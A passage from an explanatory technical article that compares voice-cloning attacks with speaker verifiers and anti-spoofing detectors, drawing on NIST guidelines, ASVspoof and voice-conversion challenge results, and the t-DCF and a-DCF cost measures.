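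Letting customers say anything makes calls easier, but it removes a protection against replayed recordings. Wu and Li explained in 2014 that a system requiring a particular phrase rejects a replayed recording unless the attacker has a recording of that phrase. Requiring a phrase is a much weaker protection against cloning, which can produce any words.

Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Amazon Connect Voice ID, its speaker-verification service for call centres, in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a consultant who blamed Amazon's handling of the product and its lack of investment. Amazon also recommended another supplier, Pindrop, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that companies are giving up on voice verification because of cloning.

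Banks more often talk about adding checks. An executive quoted in American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* recommends combining something the customer knows, something they have and something they are, without abandoning biometrics. The BBC test shows why the combination matters, because a distant attacker would not have had the registered phone. The benefit is lost if the bank accepts the voice alone whenever a caller uses an unfamiliar phone, since a clone then has to fool only the verifier.

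### The American rule against voice

The US standards institute NIST goes further than the banks and prohibits voice verification. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets its current rules for proving identity to government services, replacing a version from March 2020, and states that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The guidelines allow other biometrics, such as fingerprints and faces, only together with a physical device that the user holds, and the user must always have a non-biometric alternative. Private banks don't have to follow these rules.

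NIST requires permitted biometrics to have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better, the same rate the Mandarin study aimed for. This requirement applies to zero-effort impostors, who do not try to imitate the target. Wu and Li had likewise distinguished impostors who use no technology from attackers who use voice conversion or something similar. A verifier could meet the required rate for zero-effort impostors and still accept most clones, as the verifier in the Mandarin study did with two of the three cloning systems.

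Limits on repeated attempts are designed to stop guessing, and they similarly offer little protection against a good imitation. NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system also detects fake biometrics and meets the other requirements. A stranger with a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt would succeed within five attempts about 0.05% of the time. A clone with RVC's 43.1% chance would succeed 94% of the time if the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts with one clone are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

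NIST has a separate measure for deliberate attacks, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the share of attacks with a fake biometric that a system accepts as the target. The guidelines recommend a rate below 7% in testing before deployment. The acceptance rates in the Mandarin study are the same kind of measure, and the lowest was 43.1%. In the 2020 challenge's same-language task, only four of the 31 conversion systems had acceptance rates below 7%, and the highest similarity EER among those four was 1%.

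## Anti-spoofing detectors on the same speech

The verifier in the Mandarin study accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* also tested an anti-spoofing detector on clones from the same three systems. The detector separated nearly all of them from genuine speech, with an EER of 0.83%.

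### How a detector works

Each recording in a detector's training set is labelled genuine or synthetic. Many people's voices appear under each label, so knowing who is speaking is little help in predicting it. Regular differences between recorded and generated speech are more helpful, such as breaks in the phase of the sound wave where a vocoder has joined it badly. Engineers call these differences artefacts, and only some are audible.

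*Teffic-Audio* (2026), a technical report by the Amphion Team, describes a typical recent design. A large pretrained speech model turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, a pooling layer condenses the sequence into one vector, and a small classifier converts that vector into a probability $p$ that the speech is synthetic. For each training recording, the loss is

$$L=-\bigl[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

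where $y$ is 1 for synthetic speech and 0 for genuine speech. A genuine recording adds 0.1 to the total loss if the network gives it a probability of .1, and 2.3 if the network gives it .9. Training adjusts the whole network to lower the total.

This design is mostly the same as that of the verifiers described earlier, but it uses different training labels and no enrolment recording. A perfect detector should therefore accept a stranger who phones a bank and speaks normally.

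A detector usually learns from the output of older systems, whereas the classifier in a two-sample test learns from the output of the system under test. A high detection EER can therefore mean that the speech has few artefacts, or that it has artefacts the detector never learned to find.

### The 2018 benchmark

Kinnunen, Lorenzo-Trueba and colleagues (2018), in *A Spoofing Benchmark for the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge*, proposed measuring the quality of converted speech with a detector, to supplement listening tests, which are slow and expensive. They kept one detector fixed and compared conversion systems by their detection EERs, with 50% as the ideal.

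Their detector was simpler than today's. It consisted of two statistical models, one fitted to genuine speech and one to artificial speech. Each described the typical sound of its class as a mixture of 2,048 bell curves. The score for a recording $Y$ was

$$\ell(Y)=\log\frac{p(Y\mid\text{genuine})}{p(Y\mid\text{artificial})}$$

so a positive score meant that the recording was more typical of genuine speech.

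The researchers trained the detector on the output of 18 systems from the 2016 challenge and didn't adjust it after seeing the 2018 entries. This kept the comparison fair and reflects how a bank has to choose a detector before it knows what attackers will use.

The detector had two versions. One used only the changes in the spectrum from moment to moment, and the other also used the spectrum itself. These are five of the 24 systems:

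| System | Method of generating the waveform | Detection EER, changes only | Detection EER, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| N11 | Vocoder (STRAIGHT) | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| N10 | Neural vocoder (WaveNet) | 4.6% | 15.6% |
| N12 | Filtering the source recording | 41.0% | 23.5% |
| N05 | SuperVP | 41.4% | 32.2% |
| D02 | Vocoder (World) | 43.9% | 49.0% |

In the corrected results, six systems have an EER above 30% with the first version of the detector, and two do with the second. The abstract, which says that every system was below 30%, predates the correction. The researchers later found that some genuine recordings were in both the training and the test data, which had made the original EERs too low.

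Listeners rated N10 the most natural, with an average of about 4.1 out of 5, yet its detection EER was only 4.6%. The researchers suspect that its vocoder's coarse rounding of the waveform left traces that people can't hear.

D02 had the highest detection EER for a different reason. Listeners found that its output sounded very like the source speaker and nothing like the target, so it had probably changed the recording very little. A system that returned the source recording untouched should have a detection EER of about 50%, since its output would be genuine speech. The similarity EER would reveal such a system, because its output would still have the source speaker's voice.

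The choice of features also changed the order of the systems. N12's EER fell from 41.0% to 23.5% when the detector used all the features, while that of N09, another system with a conventional vocoder, rose from 1.2% to 13.2%. Kinnunen and colleagues suspected that their detectors had overfitted the training data. An earlier experiment of theirs also suggests this. A detector trained on a 2015 collection of synthetic speech had an EER of 0.4% on other recordings from that collection, but 35% on the 2016 challenge entries.

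### Similarity and detection in the 2020 challenge

Das and colleagues ran a verifier and a detector on speech from every system in the 2020 challenge. They trained the detector, a small neural network, on the ASVspoof 2019 collection, which comes from a series of competitions in detecting fake speech.

| System | Task | Similarity EER | Accepted by the verifier | Detection EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
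| T30 | Same language | 46.0% | 99.8% | 2.0% |
| T03 | Same language | 23.0% | 82.0% | 0.8% |
| T14 | Same language | 1.0% | 6.0% | 62.0% |
| T08 | Same language | 0.5% | 0.5% | 38.0% |
| T10 | Same language | 51.0% | 100.0% | 44.0% |
| T10 | Cross-language | 45.6% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

T30 came close to the ideal similarity EER, but its speech was among the easiest to detect as synthetic. A bank with only a verifier would have accepted almost all of its conversions. Adding this detector could have stopped nearly all of them.

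T14 was the opposite case. The verifier easily distinguished T14's output from the target speaker's recordings, while the detector tended to score that output as more genuine than real speech. Reversing the detector's decisions would have reduced the EER to 38%.

T10 got past both models. In the cross-language task, the verifier accepted 97.5% of its conversions, and the detector did no better than chance.

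Similarity EER and detection EER were almost uncorrelated across the 31 systems in the same-language task (correlation −0.02, calculated from the published figures).

The detection EER also predicted listeners' ratings poorly. In the same-language task, its correlation with rated similarity was 0.07, and its correlation with rated naturalness was 0.00 for English listeners and −0.03 for Japanese listeners. The cross-language correlations were a little higher, between 0.19 and 0.29, but none was statistically significant.

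Das and colleagues had expected the detector to be more useful than this. They attribute the result to entrants' use of ten types of vocoder, many of them missing from the detector's training data, and expect detection to become much easier once training data include the new methods. The detection EERs in the table therefore partly measure how unfamiliar each system was to the detector in 2020, and today's detectors would probably give different figures for the same recordings.

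### Detection from ASVspoof 5 to 2026

More recent competitions deliberately test detectors on unfamiliar speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth competition in the series, which used crowdsourced recordings from many more speakers than before, in varied acoustic conditions. Contributors made the fake speech, which the organisers tested against stand-in detectors. For the first time, the collection included adversarial attacks, which are recordings altered to defeat a model. These attacks seriously degraded the organisers' baseline systems, though the competitors' systems did much better.

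According to *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024), the training data had eight kinds of attack and the final test had sixteen, so at least half of the kinds in the test were new to a detector trained only on the training data.

One competition still covers only one collection of speech. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, set up a public leaderboard that runs every detector on 14 collections. They began with 12 open-source detectors and three commercial ones. Four of the 15 show the range:

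| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | CodecFake | All 14 collections pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whispeak (commercial) | 0.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| XLSR+SLS | 0.2% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 33.4% | 15.7% |
| Nes2NetX | 0.1% | 22.1% | 7.8% | 39.3% | 17.0% |
| AASIST | 0.8% | 35.5% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 33.2% |

In-the-Wild contains real and fake clips of public figures from social media and video sites. CodecFake contains speech that neural audio codecs have compressed and rebuilt.

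A detector's low EER on one collection is weak evidence that it will do well on another. The open-source detectors in the table were all trained on ASVspoof 2019 and had EERs below 1% on it. AASIST's EER rose from 0.8% there to 43% on the clips from the internet, which is close to guessing. Nes2NetX had the best result on ASVspoof 2019 but was wrong more than a third of the time on CodecFake.

The pooled figure uses a single threshold for all 14 collections, which makes a low EER harder to achieve. XLSR Mamba, another open-source detector, had an average EER of 14.2% when each collection had its own threshold, but its pooled EER was 20.1%. Its scores evidently shifted up or down from one collection to the next. The pooled figure is more realistic, since a bank can't change its threshold according to the software a caller has used. It still understates the error in real use a little, because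 the threshold is chosen from the test scores.

When Dowerah and colleagues added reverberation to the ASVspoof 5 recordings, the EERs of three strong open-source detectors rose by about half.

The detector in *Teffic-Audio*, published in July 2026, has a pooled EER of 1.45% on the same 14 collections. That is the lowest of any public system on the leaderboard and about half of Whispeak's figure from September 2025. The Amphion Team credits the training data more than the network. They used 19 openly available collections, 14 of deepfake speech and five of genuine speech. In each round of training they drew 1,000 recordings from every speech generator, so that no large collection dominated, and matched them with an equal number of genuine recordings. They also distorted many recordings with noise, echo, telephone filtering, compression and lost data packets.

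Even a version with only four of the encoder's 24 layers had a pooled EER of 3.3%, close to the previous year's best result.

The training data include the official training portions of some of the collections in the test. Many of those collections use different speech generators for training and testing, so the detector still faced unfamiliar speech. But it had already learned how recordings in those collections sound, whereas an operator's detector might not have been trained on recordings like those of its own callers. The 1.45% is good evidence that broad training works, but weaker evidence of how well the detector would handle speech from a new cloning service.

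### Speech from unfamiliar generators

The detector in the Mandarin study shows how badly narrow training can fail. It combined XLS-R, a large multilingual speech model, with AASIST, and it learned from only three cloning systems. Its results on other speech were:

| Test speech | Detection EER |
|---|---|
| Mandarin clones from the three training systems | 0.83% |
| English speech from ASVspoof 2021, first track | 3.48% |
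| English speech from ASVspoof 2021, second track | 4.59% |
| Mandarin clones with loud background noise | 16.24% |
| Speech from eight newer text-to-speech systems | 24.84% |

The last test had 326 recordings, 157 genuine and 169 synthetic, so the margin of error is about five percentage points. Even an EER of 20% would be about 24 times the original figure.

Changing the language reduced the detector's performance less than switching to recent generators did, although the ASVspoof 2021 attacks were also new to the detector. Many of the failures involved high-quality diffusion systems, which produce natural rhythm and breathing. The detector had learned the traces of older vocoders, and diffusion systems leave different traces. Most of the eight recent generators were closed products or public demonstrations. If the recordings were samples the developers chose to publish, they may be better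 than what an ordinary user would get.

The noise problem was much easier to solve because noise can be simulated in advance, whereas nobody can add the output of an unreleased speech generator to a training set. Training the detector on artificially distorted recordings cut its EER in noise from 16.24% to 2.55% and also lowered its EER on clean speech.

This result comes from a detector with three cloning systems in its training data, so it doesn't show how well the best detectors of 2026 would do on the same eight systems. Whispeak's leaderboard results suggest that stronger detectors have the same problem to a lesser degree. Its EER was 0.4% on ASVspoof 2019 and 9.9% on ASVspoof 5.

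These failures make a high detection EER hard for developers of voice-cloning systems to interpret, since a new system may score well against an old detector simply because it is new.

### The EER of spoofing-aware verification

A bank should accept a caller only if the voice is the customer's and the speech is genuine. It must distinguish the customer's real voice from a stranger's real voice and from a clone of the customer's voice. Researchers call this task spoofing-aware or spoofing-robust speaker verification.

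The simplest measure of success is an EER in which the customer's real speech forms one group and everything else forms the other. Researchers call it the SASV-EER. Asali, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026), in *ELEAT-SAGA*, compare several systems on ASVspoof 2019:

| System | SASV-EER |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone (ECAPA-TDNN) | 23.84% |
| Detector alone (AASIST) | 24.38% |
| The two combined by *ELEAT-SAGA* | 1.22% |

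The verifier and the detector did about equally badly, the verifier because it accepted too many clones of the right person's voice and the detector because it could not reject genuine speech by the wrong person. To combine them, Asali and colleagues convert the detector's output into a number between 0 and 1 and multiply the speaker information by it. The number is near 0 for speech that seems synthetic, so a good match with the customer's voice counts for little.

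One weak part can still limit a combined system. On SpoofCeleb, a collection of noisier real-world recordings and clones made from them, the detector alone had an EER of 0.26%. The better of the two verifiers had an EER of 4.14% on genuine speech, and the best combined system had a SASV-EER of 5.02%. Nearly all of the combined system's error probably came from failing to tell speakers apart.

Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, advise against using the SASV-EER at all because its value depends on the proportion of clones among the impostors in the test. Suppose that a verifier never accepts a stranger and has a similarity EER of 30% on clones, with normally distributed scores. With the same verifier and the same clones, the SASV-EER is about 7% if a tenth of the impostor recordings are clones, 21% if half are, and 28% if nine in ten are.

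Shim and colleagues prefer a measure with explicit assumptions about how common each kind of caller is and how serious each kind of mistake is. For anyone who has to report EERs, they recommend separate ones for strangers (SV-EER) and clones (SPF-EER).

### The tandem cost, and why T08 scored 1.00

*t-DCF* (2018) introduced the first such measure for this task, the tandem detection cost function. It assumes that the detector passes only the recordings it accepts to the verifier, and that the caller gets in only if both accept.

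Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, give a version for a verifier that is already in place, so that only the detector's threshold $\tau$ can change:

$$\text{cost}(\tau)=C_0+C_1\,P_{\text{miss}}(\tau)+C_2\,P_{\text{fa}}(\tau)$$

Here $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of genuine recordings that the detector wrongly blocks, and $P_{\text{fa}}$ is the share of synthetic ones that it lets through. The three constants are:

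- $C_0$, the cost of the verifier's own mistakes with genuine callers
- $C_1$, the cost of blocking genuine speech, which is the share of callers who are real customers times the cost of turning one away, minus $C_0$
- $C_2$, the cost of letting clones through the gate, which is the share of callers who use clones, times the cost of accepting one, times the share of clones that the verifier accepts

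The formula assumes that the detector and the verifier make their mistakes independently.

Das and colleagues assumed that half of all calls used clones, 49.5% came from real customers and 0.5% came from strangers. They penalized accepting any impostor ten times as heavily as turning away a customer. With a verification EER of 0.5%, these assumptions give $C_0=0.003$ and $C_1=0.492$. $C_2$ is five times the share of a system's conversions that the verifier accepts.

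The published figure is the detector's lowest cost at any threshold, divided by the cost of accepting everything or blocking everything, whichever has the lower cost. A value of 1.00 means that the detector is no better than accepting everything or blocking everything.

For T08, the verifier accepted only 0.5% of the conversions, so $C_2$ is 0.025, about a twentieth of $C_1$. The detector reduces the cost only if

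$$C_1\,P_{\text{miss}}<C_2\,(1-P_{\text{fa}})$$

which means that for every 1% of genuine speech it blocks, it has to catch about 20% of the conversions. With a detection EER of 38%, it blocked 38% of the genuine speech at the threshold where it caught 62% of the conversions. No threshold met the requirement, so the cheapest choice was to let everything through and leave the work to the verifier. That is the definition of a cost of 1.00.

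The same result is certain for any system whose speech the verifier always rejects, however good the detector is. For example, the verifier accepted none of T12's conversions, so $C_2$ is zero.

A tandem cost of 1.00 thus has two very different causes, and the division hides which one applies. Multiplying the published figures back gives the actual cost per call, in units of one wrongly rejected customer:

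| System, same-language task | Accepted by the verifier | Detection EER | Published tandem cost | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T10 | 100.0% | 44.0% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| T14 | 6.0% | 62.0% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| T08 | 0.5% | 38.0% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| T30 | 99.8% | 2.0% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| T12 | 0.0% | 31.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 |

T10 would have cost the bank about 15 times as much as T08, although T08 has the worse published score. T08 was close to harmless, costing about the same per call as T30 with a good detector in place.

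Das and colleagues explain T08's score in much the same way and note that the bank might have been better off without the detector. But they also say that a cost of 1.00 means an attack makes the whole system useless, and they list the five systems with the highest costs as potential threats. In the same-language task, those five include T06, T08 and T12. The ranking is misleading for these three because the verifier accepted at most 0.5% of the conversions from each.

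### The architecture-agnostic cost

The tandem cost needs separate scores from a detector and a verifier that work in sequence. Many newer systems merge the two models and produce a single score, so Shim and colleagues proposed the architecture-agnostic detection cost function, or a-DCF:

$$\text{a-DCF}(t)=c_1q_1E_1(t)+c_2q_2E_2(t)+c_3q_3E_3(t)$$

The three terms cover, in order, rejected customers, accepted strangers and accepted clones. Each $c$ is the cost of one mistake, each $q$ is the assumed share of that kind of caller, and each $E$ is the error rate at threshold $t$. As with the tandem cost, researchers usually report the lowest value over all thresholds, divided by the cost of accepting or rejecting everyone. This divisor depends only on the assumed costs and shares of callers, so it is the same for every attack, and a harmless system like T08 can't get the worst score just because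 the verifier already stops it.

Suppose a system rejects 2% of customers and accepts 0.1% of strangers and 10% of clones, and that accepting an impostor costs ten times as much as rejecting a customer. If 90% of callers are customers, 5% are strangers and 5% use clones, the a-DCF is 0.069, or 0.076 after the division. If 1% use clones and 9% are strangers, the value after the division falls to 0.032. The result still depends on the mix of callers, but here readers can see the assumed mix and change it.

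According to *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024), ASVspoof 5 used the a-DCF as the main measure in one of its two tracks. Researchers have since trained systems to minimise it directly. In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues adjusted a verifier and a detector together to minimise it and reached an a-DCF of 0.196 on ASVspoof 5, about a fifth of the value for the best fixed decision. The combined system had an EER of 7.6% in separating the target's genuine speech from spoofed speech.

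Asali and colleagues' best system had an a-DCF of 0.030 on ASVspoof 2019, an older and much easier collection. The gap between the two figures is probably due more to the collections than to the systems.

### What to report beside a similarity EER

A similarity EER of 46%, like T30's, is compatible with speech that a detector catches almost every time, and 45.6%, like T10's, with speech that a detector can't catch at all. An assessment of how dangerous a voice-cloning system is should therefore add at least the following:

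1. **Detection EERs from two or more current detectors, with their training data.** N12's EER was 41% or 23.5% depending on the detector's features, so one figure could mislead in either direction. The list of training data shows whether the detector had seen similar speech before.

2. **The detection EER after retraining on the system's own output.** The test recordings should come from speakers who were not in the training data. If the EER falls from 40% to 2%, the system was merely unfamiliar, and defenders could catch it once they had samples. If it stays near 40%, the system is a lasting problem. The tracing EER of kNN-VC fell from about 50% to 8% in much the same way, after researchers trained a verifier on its output.

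3. **The share of recordings that pass both a verifier and a detector.** Researchers should fix both thresholds beforehand on genuine speech, as a bank would have to. They also need to count the recordings that pass both, because the separate rates don't settle the answer. If a verifier accepts 80% of clones and a detector lets 25% through, the share that passes both could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. Multiplying the rates gives 20%, but only if the mistakes are independent.

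4. **The share of genuine recordings that the same thresholds reject.** Any detector can stop every clone by rejecting everyone. The genuine recordings should include telephone calls and noisy rooms, since both can make real speech look suspicious.

5. **Listeners' answers to two separate questions.** One is whether the voice is the target's and the other is whether it is real, since people accept many clones as the right person and are poor at noticing synthesis.

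If there is room for only one extra figure, the third is the most useful for a bank because it comes closest to the chance that an attack succeeds. For a family that might receive a fake call, the listeners' answers matter more, since there may be no verifier or detector involved.

The a-DCF can summarise the third and fourth items in one number, but the error rates should appear beside it so readers with different assumptions can recalculate the cost. The detector's release date should also appear, because the best pooled EER on the public leaderboard halved in ten months.
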